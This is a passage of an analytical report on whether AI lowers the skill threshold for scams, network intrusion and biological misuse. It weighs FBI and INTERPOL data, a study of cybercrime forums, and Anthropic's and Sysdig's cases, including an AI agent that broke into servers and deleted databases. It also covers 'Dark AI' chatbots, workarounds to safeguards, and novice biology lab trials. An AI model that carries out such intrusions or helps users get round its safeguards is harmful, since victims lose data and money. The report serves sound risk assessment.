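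Seventeen countries out of 36 is 47%, and three out of 36 is 8%, so the 55% is almost certainly the share of countries that chose one of these answers. The share of crimes could be far smaller. AI would have played a part in about 7% of cases if "occasionally" meant 5% of cases, "frequently" meant half, the remaining countries had no such cases, and every country had the same amount of cybercrime. The answers may also be unreliable, since INTERPOL reports that most frontline officers and investigators have no training in recognising AI-generated content.

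According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), victims filed about a million complaints of internet crime in 2025 and reported losses of $20.9 billion. About 22,000 of these complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Victims linked AI to $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams, and to $19 million of the $929 million lost to romance scams. The FBI warns that many victims do not realise AI may have been involved.

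| Source | Who provided the information | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | People who filed complaints | AI in 2% of complaints and 4% of losses |
| INTERPOL | Authorities in 36 African countries | AI "occasionally" or "frequently" in cases, in 55% of countries |
| Gressel and colleagues | 34 insiders at scam syndicates | Daily use of AI, by all 34 |

The FBI says that organised groups in Southeast Asia, using trafficked labour, carry out most cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025. If the 34 insiders are typical, AI played some part in most of those scams. This is compatible with the fact that victims linked only 7% of all investment losses to AI, because someone who receives a well-translated message has no reason to suspect that AI wrote it.

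Even a perfect count of AI-linked crimes would not show how many of them AI had caused, because a scammer who used ChatGPT to polish a message might have stolen the same money without it. Total losses do not show this either. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% in 2025, but they had risen by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT was released. The FBI's comparison tables have no AI category for 2023 or 2024, so they do not yet show a trend in AI-linked complaints.

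In Africa, reported losses from cybercrime rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, while the number of identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. Both increased about two and a half times, so the average loss stayed at roughly $5,500. Offenders seem to have reached more people without taking more from each. Existing gangs working faster would produce this pattern, but so would more gangs or better reporting by victims. A United Nations estimate of at least $88 billion lost in Asia and the Pacific in 2025 has the same limitation, because it does not show how many people stole the money.

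INTERPOL claims that people with few skills can now carry out serious cybercrime, partly because of AI and partly because they can buy criminal services online, but it doesn't estimate how many such people there are. To distinguish new entrants from existing gangs becoming busier, investigators would need to know how many separate groups are operating and how many victims each has.

### How well the prediction holds up

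The task models predicted that AI would mostly help existing scammers reach more people with less labour. The best evidence supports the prediction that existing scammers would benefit most. Established syndicates use AI every day, mainly for conversational work that already required little expertise, while specialists still take the money. The predicted reduction in labour had not happened by 2025, because trafficked workers cost the syndicates less than AI did. It is also unclear how much of the growth in victims AI caused.

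There is no good evidence that newcomers account for most of the growth in scams, but the available studies would probably have missed them. The prediction is most likely to fail for simple frauds against people in other countries. Fluent writing was the hardest step in these frauds, and a beginner can now copy it from a chatbot. The offender also needs only one small payment from each victim, with no long final stage that requires a specialist.

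## Malware and network intrusion: skill that could already be bought

Since the 2000s, offenders have been able to buy a lot of the technical expertise needed to break into a company's network. An AI that writes malware does not lower the skill threshold for someone who could already buy the malware. So although network intrusion takes much more expertise than messaging the victim of a romance scam, AI may not open it to far more people.

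### How hacking became a service

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) traces the history of this market. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a small number of fairly skilled people built their own tools and used them to break into corporate and government networks. Larger communities of hackers formed online during the 1990s, and beginners ran other people's tools without really understanding them. More experienced hackers called these beginners "script kiddies", or "skids".

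Some hackers then began to sell their tools. The tools were hard to use, so a second market grew for help configuring and operating them. Producers eventually found it more profitable to sell access to a working tool and the help together, which is known as cybercrime-as-a-service. Groups also specialised. Some now break into systems and sell the access, while others rent out botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Most cybercrime today reuses code, templates and scripts that already circulate online.

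The entry rule shows how each stage changed the skill threshold. Suppose an attack requires someone to write a tool (level 8), configure it (level 6), operate it (level 4) and collect the money (level 3). A market in tools lowers the threshold from 8 to 6. Paid help with configuration lowers it to 4, and a service that operates the tool for the customer lowers it to 3. If an AI can then do the first three tasks perfectly, the threshold stays at 3.

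A ready-made tool does much the same thing for every customer, which is enough for attacks on thousands of poorly protected computers. But someone who wants to get into one well-defended company has to work out how its network is arranged and change plans when something fails. This kind of improvised work is harder to sell as a standard product, although an attacker with enough money might hire someone to do it. Once AI can improvise, it could therefore open advanced intrusions to more new people than simpler attacks.

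### What offenders say about AI

Hughes and colleagues studied how offenders use AI by searching CrimeBB, a database of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. They searched for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", which means telling an AI in plain language what a program should do and paying little attention to the code it writes. They kept whole discussion threads to keep replies in context, and dropped any that began before November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. This left 97,895 threads, the latest from December 2025.

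The researchers could not read every thread, so they used software to group the threads into 122 topics. Two researchers then read 3,203 threads closely: 300 from a random sample, 300 from a sample spread across the topics, and 2,603 that a language model had picked out as relevant to vibe coding. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

It mattered that the researchers did not rely on the language model alone to select threads. The threads it selected were longer and more detailed, but they made AI-assisted coding look much more common than it was and left out other uses of AI that were far more widespread. The researchers also used the model to label threads in which AI had helped someone overcome a barrier. The labels were wrong so often that the researchers did not use them, so the study has no count of people whom AI enabled to do something new.

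Beginners seemed to gain little. Many asked for free access to "Dark AI", meaning chatbots that sellers advertised as having no safety restrictions, but hardly anyone described doing anything useful with one. People who said they had developed one such product admitted it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that these chatbots had helped beginners learn hacking or build working tools; beginners got more use out of ready-made scripts.

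Several forum users explained why. One said that people who don't know the basics of programming can't tell which part of the code has broken, and will even struggle to ask the AI to fix it. A ready-made script avoids this problem because someone else has already done the hidden step of checking that it works.

People who could already program gained more. AI saved them time looking up error messages and consulting reference sheets, although they spent some of that time checking the AI's code. Even they mostly used AI for ordinary programming, and many of the success stories came from their lawful jobs or hobbies. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new security flaw or to improve malware significantly.

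AI had its largest effects outside hacking. Forum users adopted it to run social media bots, write the opening messages of frauds, and commit search fraud, which involves filling websites with text so they rank higher on Google and earn advertising money. Each fake page or account earns very little, so these schemes depended on automation long before language models. AI made them easier to expand but also hurt their profits. Google now shows AI summaries above its search results, which reduces visits to the fake sites, and some romance scammers complained that they were losing victims to chatbots.

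Hughes and colleagues later added data up to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads. They found that forum users had begun using Claude widely for coding in January 2026, around the same time as lawful software companies. But users still used it mainly for general programming, and newcomers complained that they could not get useful results without expertise. People often announced that they had finished a program with AI's help and then complained that they could not make money from it, so programming had evidently not been the bottleneck for them.

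The study has important limits. It covers forums that anyone can join, so it shows little about states, organised gangs or private groups. Its data end in July 2026, and the researchers read far fewer threads from 2026 than from earlier years. Offenders who have found a profitable use for AI may also keep quiet about it.

In reply to the last point, Hughes and colleagues say that if AI were working well, they would expect someone to be selling tools or guides based on it. This is a good argument about products, because sellers have to advertise, but it is weaker for a beginner who uses an AI agent alone and never needs to buy anything or ask for help. The researchers believe that newcomers value the company on the forums as much as the knowledge, but someone who only wants to carry out an attack may not. The study could therefore miss the people who no longer need the market because of AI.

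### Intrusions and ransomware in which AI did much of the work

The cases published by AI and security companies are very different from the forum discussions. Anthropic (2025) reported in August that a criminal with only basic coding skills had used Claude to develop several kinds of ransomware and sold them to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. The seller apparently could not have built or repaired the ransomware's most important parts without AI.

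This person was new to the business of making ransomware. It isn't clear that the customers gained a new ability, because criminals could already buy ransomware and a sale does not prove that the product worked. If many more people can make ransomware, the main effects may be more sellers and lower prices. The seller still had to find buyers and persuade them to pay.

The same report describes a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Claude helped break into networks, chose which data to take and worked out how much to demand. Anthropic describes the criminal as sophisticated and says the work would otherwise have required a team, so Claude seems to have made an already capable criminal faster.

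Another of Anthropic's cases from that August is a better example of deskilling, although it did not involve breaking into a network. North Korean workers who could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at large American companies. North Korea had previously put such workers through years of specialised training, and its training capacity had limited how many it could place. A remote programmer works almost entirely in language and code, so AI could do the hardest part of the job.

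In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a more ambitious operation. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had gone after about 30 targets and used AI for 80 to 90% of the work. Some security experts doubted that figure, and Hughes and colleagues cite an article suggesting that the AI often failed.

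Even if the figure is correct, it measures labour saved and does not show that a beginner could have run the campaign. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) found in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that the group used 30 known attack techniques, about as many as dozens of less dangerous users of Claude. The software it had built around Claude set it apart, because it let the AI operate existing security-testing tools and carry out many stages of an attack in sequence. Building that software was the skilled work that remained, so in this case AI helped experts work faster.

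A less capable attacker, a Russian speaker, used commercial AI tools in early 2026 to get into more than 600 firewalls (devices that guard the edge of a network) in over 55 countries, according to Amazon's security researchers. The Record reports that the researchers rated the attacker's skill as low to medium but associated the scale of the campaign with larger groups. The attacker relied on weak passwords and exposed settings, and mostly failed against better-protected systems, according to Expert Insights' *AI-Augmented Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Across 55 Countries* (2026). AI seems to have let this person repeat simple attacks on a huge scale, but not carry out advanced ones.

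### The ransomware attack that an agent carried out

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, July 2026) describes what the security company Sysdig believes to be the first ransomware attack driven by an AI agent from start to finish. The agent got into an exposed server through a known flaw, collected passwords, and attacked a separate database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted entire databases, and left a ransom note. When one of its login attempts failed, it worked out why and was running a fix 31 seconds later.

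"From beginning to end" is an exaggeration. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark said that a person had chosen the victim and set up the servers behind the operation. The agent also used a database administrator password that it had not found during the attack, so a person had probably obtained it earlier. Getting that password may have been one of the hardest steps.

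The agent also never saved the encryption key, which would worry a professional extortionist because the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The agent could see that its login had failed, but it got no feedback showing that it had discarded the key, and the operator either did not notice or did not care. The ransom note may also have given the wrong Bitcoin address. The address is a standard example from technical documentation, so any payment might have gone to a stranger.

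An unskilled operator could have made these mistakes, but so could a skilled one who was not paying attention. Nobody knows who the operator was, so we cannot say with confidence whether this was a new entrant or an expert working faster. The case does show that an attack can fail commercially and still do serious damage, since the victim lost the data anyway.

Clark concludes that the skill required to run ransomware has "dropped to whatever it costs to run an agent". That goes beyond the evidence, which is one attack in which a person apparently supplied the password. Sysdig also sells protection against such attacks, but its account of what the agent did is detailed, and the speed of the corrections is hard to explain if a person was typing.

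### When one system does the whole chain

Clark says that none of the techniques in the attack was new or sophisticated, and that the attack was notable because an AI had combined them. Combining techniques is itself a task, which a list of the steps in an attack can easily leave out. It requires looking at the result of each step, deciding what to do next and noticing when the plan is not working.

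Suppose an attack has three technical steps that require skill levels 4, 6 and 8. Deciding what to do between steps requires level 7, and choosing a victim and collecting the money require level 2. An offender who can buy a tool for each technical step still needs level 7, and AI tools that do those steps better or more cheaply don't change that. An agent that can also decide what to do next lowers the threshold to 2, even if it does the technical steps no better than the tools did. Years of progress on separate steps may therefore enable no new offenders until a single system connects the steps, which may enable a great many at once.

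The agent's reliability also matters. If an attack has ten independent steps and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time, it will complete about 11% of its attacks. At 95% per step it will complete 60%, and at 99%, 90%. The 80% agent is already useful to an offender who does not care who the victim is, because attacks on 100 similar companies would produce about 11 successes. But an offender needs a much better agent to get into one particular company with only a few chances before its staff notice.

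AI should therefore lower the skill needed for opportunistic attacks before it lowers the skill needed to attack a chosen, well-defended target. The firewall campaign fits this pattern, since the offender got into more than 600 devices but had limited success against stronger defences.

In the November 2025 campaign, the attackers had to build the software that connected the steps, but offenders may no longer need that skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, says that anyone can now download software that does much of the same work, and that several groups used it. Criminals also trade in stolen access to AI models. A beginner can therefore get a ready-made agent in much the same way as script kiddies got their tools.

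Hughes and colleagues describe two possible futures for cybercrime. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", a name borrowed from a science fiction series, one person can run a packaged set of agents that does the work of a criminal gang. In "vibercrime", AI helps offenders with coding and routine administration, but the business of cybercrime stays much the same. They found only faint signs of the first future on the forums. They saw almost no discussion of using agents for the administrative work behind cybercrime, and no market in services that did so.

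### Whether skill and ability have come apart

In the July 2026 essay cited in the discussion of predictions, Schneier argues that skill and ability were practically the same thing for most of history, and that computers have separated them. In 1998, members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes, which would have required real skill. Script kiddies could later do damage without that skill by using tools other people had written. Schneier believes AI is now dramatically widening the gap between skill and ability.

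Hughes and colleagues accept most of that history but draw a different conclusion from it. If ready-made tools already let unskilled people carry out attacks, AI has less to add. The University of Edinburgh, where Collier works, says the forum research shows that most cybercrime is already "heavily industrialised, deskilled" and dependent on automated tools, so AI has brought gradual change. In May 2026, Collier advised industry not to panic yet.

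The two sides also disagree about safeguards. Schneier says that smaller models, which people can run on their own computers without restrictions, are as good as the leading companies' models, especially when several work together, so he expects safeguards to delay misuse only briefly. But forum users reported that the unrestricted models they could run themselves were slower and much less useful, and that ways around the mainstream models' safeguards usually stopped working within days or a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards do hold beginners back. Their evidence covers ordinary offenders' experience up to mid-2026, which could change quickly as free models improve.

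Guru and colleagues at Anthropic provide some evidence for Schneier's view. They analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score based on the user's threat profile, how much the AI contributed, and the actual or possible damage. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

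The researchers also saw more users with low or medium skill asking for help during live operations, requests that had previously come mainly from the most dangerous users. Such work is improvised and hard to buy ready-made, so the models predict that AI should lower the threshold there. But this use was still unusual. Only 6.5% of the accounts used AI to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, while 69% used it to develop malware or other tools.

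But the risk score does not measure whether an attack succeeded, so a beginner who asks for help with an ambitious attack and fails could still get a high score. The 832 accounts also included only those Anthropic had enough detail about, and the company admits that better detection may explain part of the increase. The results show that unskilled people are attempting more dangerous things with AI, but not that they can do them.

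Anthropic's September 2026 report goes further and states that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The table describes four of the operations behind this claim.

| Operator | Reported outcome | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Group with apparent links to Russian state espionage | Targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Experienced |
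| Criminals with suspected links to the ShinyHunters group | Took data belonging to about 200 customers of one software company | Established criminals |
| Chinese-speaking team | Targeted about 50 organisations and found previously unknown flaws in a security product | At least two were computing students, one of whom had worked as an intern at a security company |
| One French-speaking political activist | Gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets | Unknown |

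AI made the first two groups faster, but they would have been dangerous without it. The Russian-linked group had agents that rebuilt its malware automatically whenever security products detected it, and the criminals sometimes went from first access to large-scale theft within hours.

The task models would lead us to expect newcomers like these students first, because they already had much of the relevant training. Their team's agents searched for flaws around the clock and produced more than a dozen possible discoveries in one month. Hughes and colleagues found no credible reports on the forums of anyone using AI to discover a new flaw. Forum users may be much less capable than this team, or people who find valuable flaws may not post about them.

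The activist comes closest to what Schneier describes. Working alone, the activist broke into political parties, media outlets and their suppliers, and built a database that let anyone look up supporters of a political movement by name. Anthropic presents the case as evidence that AI is turning minor activists into serious threats. But the activist also developed, with Claude's help, a previously undocumented way to break into websites. We don't know what the activist could do beforehand, so we can't tell how much of the skill came from the AI.

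Anthropic's claim also conflates labour and expertise, which are separate in the task models. The report convincingly shows that one person can now do work that used to take a team, but that person may be an expert using AI to replace the team's labour. Showing that the skill threshold has fallen would require a case in which the person is known to lack the expertise.

The forum study and Anthropic's cases are consistent with each other. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they are not typical, while the forums are full of ordinary offenders. Thousands of beginners could be failing with AI while a few succeed, which would explain both sets of evidence. None of the attackers in Anthropic's cyber cases used the company's most powerful models, so the cases are also a poor guide to the most a beginner could do with AI now.

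Both sources suggest that making money from an attack still depends on people. Anthropic found that even in the most automated operations, people chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned stolen data into money. Forum users complained that they could write software with AI but could not earn anything from it. Someone who attacks for political reasons, like the French-speaking activist, does not need to make money, so agents may open destructive attacks to beginners sooner than profitable ones.

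### Easier targets

AI may also reduce the skill an attack requires by making some victims easier to attack. Collier considers this the more immediate danger, because companies are adopting poorly secured AI systems that criminals could exploit with little effort or skill. The agent in the Sysdig case first got in through software for building AI applications, which its owner had left exposed to the internet with a known flaw unfixed. Another criminal group in Anthropic's report found a method that worked on one AI company, then tried similar ones on about 30 others within four days.

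Cheaper attacks also make more victims worth attacking. Anthropic points out that most of the methods in its cases were familiar, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting old flaws that nobody had fixed, and that AI mainly made them cheaper to use. As in the example of the dog's name, this could increase the number of attacks without adding new attackers.

AI could also increase the number of expert offenders by giving more experts a motive. Many forum users worried about losing their programming jobs to AI, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that layoffs might push skilled developers into crime.

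### How far the prediction has come true

There is quite good evidence for the prediction that AI would mainly speed up experienced attackers and that newcomers would mostly carry out simple attacks. State-linked groups and established criminals have made the most convincing gains, and the firewall campaign consisted of simple attacks on a large scale. If anything, the forum study suggests that the models' estimates of how many beginners would benefit were too high, because beginners were content with tools they could already get.

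The models also predicted that advanced intrusions would open to unskilled people later, perhaps suddenly, and this may have started in 2026. Agents can now connect the stages of an attack and correct many of their own errors, and anyone can download the software for this. But none of these cases involved a person known to be untrained breaking into a well-defended organisation, and experts have clearly gained a lot, so the prediction still holds.

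It will be difficult to tell when AI has lowered the skill needed for an advanced intrusion. Investigators used to infer an attacker's skill from the quality of the attack, and Anthropic says they can no longer do so reliably. A beginner's intrusion with a good agent could look just like an expert's. To tell them apart, investigators would have to catch the attacker and find out what they could do without AI.

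## Biology: large gains on paper, small gains at the bench

Someone investigating a cyberattack usually has to guess what the attacker could have done without AI, but biology researchers can test this by recruiting people whose training they know, giving AI to some of them and comparing the results. Two studies published in February 2026 did this with AI models from 2025. AI greatly helped novices answer questions at a computer, but it made little difference to how many novices finished their tasks in a laboratory.

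### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments on eight sets of hard biology problems. Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, ran the study with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing engineered pandemics. All the participants could use the internet, and some could also use several leading AI models. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

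*Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, points out that accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17%, so people with AI still got most of the answers wrong. The warning about the ratio is fair, but the scoring was also strict. Many questions required picking every true statement from a list of four to ten, and random guessing would get a list of four right about one time in 16. Experts average only 22% on one of the eight sets, the Virology Capabilities Test, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models.

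Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the internet but not AI. Experts with the same AI might have scored higher than either group.

The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices using them did, so many participants would have done better by copying the AI's answer. They may have asked the wrong questions or rejected correct advice because they had little basis for judging it. Either way, the study understates how much AI could help a novice who trusted it.

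The results for six of the eight sets depend on how only ten people used AI. These participants had no scientific background and answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and each typically did one long task. Some participants had experience testing language models. On the other hand, the researchers gave everyone doing a long task the scientific paper it was based on, which probably made AI's contribution look smaller.

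Models have since become much better at this kind of question. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test in September 2026, more than two and a half times the experts' average. If answering such questions were the hardest part of an activity, a novice could now leave that part entirely to a model.

### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI also helps people do the physical work. Their nonprofit, Active Site, recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so many of these "novices" were biology students who had done very little laboratory work.

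The trial ran for eight weeks between June and August 2025, with a four-hour session every weekday. Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI models had their safety filters switched off. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions, teacher or help choosing materials. They could try each task as often as they liked.

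Three core tasks represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person doesn't show that AI made people less successful, nor does it suggest a large benefit.

AI seemed to help people get further. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked within the tasks. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% without, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates could be due to chance (p = 0.059), although it was clearer among people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%, p = 0.025).

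Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made someone 1.32 times as likely to complete the core sequence (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35) and 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind (0.74 to 2.62). Both intervals include 1, so the data are consistent with no effect. The researchers chose this analysis after the main results proved uninformative, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. But it makes a fourfold gain like the one in the computer study very unlikely.

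Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing, so it could easily have missed a useful gain. Gains on one task would also have been hard to see in the final result. If AI's only effect had been to raise success at growing cells from 55% to 69%, and the chance of finishing had risen in proportion, completion of the whole sequence would have gone from 6.6% to about 8.2%, a difference of one person.

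DNA assembly limited success much more. Only 12 of the 77 people with AI managed it, so at most 16% could have completed the full sequence of tasks, however well they did on the others.

Participants' reports suggest that chatbots were poorly suited to some of the work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including every AI model, presumably because a video shows hand movements that a chatbot has to describe. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

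Part of the problem may have been that participants used AI badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. But people who used AI more or uploaded more photographs were not detectably better at growing cells.

The conditions in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* were in some ways easier than real life, although the paper describes them as deliberately very challenging for novices. The researchers supplied the laboratory and all the materials, and participants did the three stages as separate exercises, without using the product of one in the next. Even the nine people who finished did not show that they could set up a laboratory and carry out a whole project alone.

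The Los Alamos pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, examined the same question on a much smaller scale. It distinguishes knowledge-based uplift from "real uplift", an AI-driven increase in an unskilled person's practical ability at the bench. The researchers gave ten people with no laboratory experience either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. With so few participants, the pilot was more useful for learning how to run such a study than for measuring an effect. If five people had AI and five did not, even four successes with AI against one without would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

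### What forecasters expected

The Active Site result surprised experts and experienced forecasters. Before it came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict it for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The table gives their median forecasts.

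| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But they expected the smallest proportional gain from AI, a factor of about 1.3, which is close to the pooled model's estimate. The superforecasters came closer on both success rates but expected AI to double the number of people who finished. Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between the groups are noisy.

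The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would deliberately or accidentally cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. So most of them treated novices' ability to do this laboratory work as only a modest part of the risk.

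The forecasters' answers to a hypothetical question fit this interpretation. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7%. So a fivefold increase in novices' success would only about double the estimated risk. That is reasonable if few of the people who gain this ability want to cause an outbreak, and if some outbreaks would start with an accident in a professional laboratory.

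The forecasters expected that if the trial were repeated with newer models, 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before anyone had looked closely at why the 2025 participants failed.

### Whether one person can have the know-how

Many people explained the trial's result by arguing that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge that a chatbot cannot pass on. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, had already made the best-known case for the importance of tacit knowledge in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme had money, trained scientists and written instructions, but the instructions were not enough to transfer a working process from one site to another. She concludes that the know-how is spread across a team, whose members each know part of it and rely on an organisation that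 lets them work together.

If she is right, AI cannot have learned some of the necessary knowledge from text because nobody wrote it down, and even a perfect AI adviser would be helping one person do the work of a group. In the task models' terms, the bundle would contain a task that no individual could do at any skill level.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply on behalf of SecureBio that the phrase "tacit knowledge" groups together skills that vary widely in difficulty. They cite earlier research that distinguishes between physical skills, expert judgement that people could write down but usually don't, and knowledge spread across a group. They think it is more useful to ask how long each skill takes to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years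 to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented.

Their main claim is that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic skills. Many people have them. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and thousands of students, some still at school, compete each year in an international contest to engineer living things.

The two sides are partly talking about different activities. A state that wants a large, dependable arsenal needs to reproduce a difficult process at several sites. A lone attacker might settle for something far less ambitious, in which case the Soviet experience would exaggerate the difficulty. The main question is whether the simplest route avoids the steps that need expert judgement. Proving publicly that it does would mean describing the route, so most readers can't check the claim and have to decide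 how far to trust the people making it.

The figures about students are weaker evidence than they seem, because students have teachers, and courses are designed so that experiments work. The Active Site trial is more relevant. More than half of the participants who had neither a teacher nor AI learned to grow cells, which surprised Hong and colleagues, who had expected this task to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. This result supports Jia and colleagues' view that beginners can learn basic skills quickly. But more than nine in ten participants failed to complete the three tasks, and the dispute is partly about why they failed.

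If Jia and colleagues are right that basic skills are enough and that hundreds of thousands of people already have them, the skill threshold was fairly low before chatbots arrived. AI could then bring in fewer new people by teaching laboratory technique than it could if those skills were rare. It would matter more as a source of plans and judgement, help that the trial's participants often didn't get.

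### Why novices failed to assemble DNA

Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks to find where people had gone wrong. They focused on the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces and method before doing anything by hand. This planning takes place entirely on a computer, so a language model should have been most useful here.

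According to the original analysis, planning went well. Of the 77 people in the group, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those requested the correct ones. Only 12 completed the task, so nearly all the failures appeared to have happened at the bench.

But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of them correct, so Rodriguez and colleagues checked what each person had used in their last attempt. Of these people, 27 had used the wrong pieces, and another four had chosen the right pieces but the wrong method.

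| | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| People who requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| People who planned correctly | 56 | 29 |
| People who completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Share of correct planners who completed it | 21% | 41% |

The reanalysis changes the explanation for most of the failures. In the original figures, of the 48 people who requested materials and didn't finish, four failed because of planning and 44 because of bench work. In the new figures, 31 failed because of planning and 17 because of bench work. The planning was poor partly because the AI models gave wrong advice.

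The 41% is best treated as an upper bound on the share of novices who could do the hands-on part with a correct plan, because Rodriguez and colleagues looked only at each person's last attempt. Someone who began with the right plan, failed at the bench, and then switched to a wrong plan would count only as a planning failure. If ten of the 31 planning failures had happened this way, the success rate would be 12 out of 39, or 31%.

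The 29 people who planned correctly may also have been more careful or capable than the rest. If so, the overall success rate would be below 41% if everyone had the correct plan. At the extreme, if none of the other 31 could have done the bench work, it would be 12 out of 60, or 20%. The rate could be above 41% if the people who planned poorly were better at bench work, but there is no particular reason to expect that.

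Even at the upper bound, practical skill would still matter a lot. If everyone who requested materials had planned correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12, and 35 would still have failed. If better planning had also doubled the number who completed all three core tasks, eight of the 77 people, or about 10%, would have done so instead of four. That is close to what forecasters expected for 2030, but the work would still have been far from easy for beginners.

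The reanalysis therefore weakens the claim that tacit knowledge explains the trial's result, but it doesn't show that tacit knowledge is unimportant. At least 17 people had a workable plan and couldn't carry it out, despite having eight weeks and unlimited attempts. SecureBio has a stake in this finding because it has argued publicly that people exaggerate the tacit knowledge barrier. Still, counting what people wrote in their notebooks leaves less room for interpretation than most arguments on the subject.

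AI seems to have helped most with growing cells, a manual task that experts thought would be hard to learn from text, and it failed at a step that required only information. This is almost the reverse of what the task models suggested. They predicted a small gain because a chatbot cannot do a beginner's manual work, but much of the trouble came from the chatbot's bad advice, a far less durable obstacle.

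According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models give better advice and are also much better at answering badly asked questions. Novices ask many questions badly, so this reduces the advantage of knowing what to ask. But the researchers tested the newer models' answers, not beginners using those models in a laboratory. The 2025 participants showed that much can still go wrong after a beginner has a correct plan.

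Newer models are also weak at deciding which experiment to run next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, and asked them what to do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria, which the researchers based on what the laboratory had decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

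However, the agents often had the necessary knowledge, because a one-sentence hint was enough for them to use it. An expert could supply that hint, but a beginner probably could not. The tasks came from drug discovery and genomics. The agents' decisions may sometimes have been reasonable even when they differed from the laboratory's, so the 41% figure may understate their judgement. Still, this is the best recent evidence that how much AI helps in a laboratory depends on the user's skill.

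### What trained biologists gain

Nobody has published a randomised laboratory trial that measures how much AI helps experts. Most of the evidence comes from planning exercises and expert opinions described in system cards, the reports that developers publish about the abilities and risks of new models.

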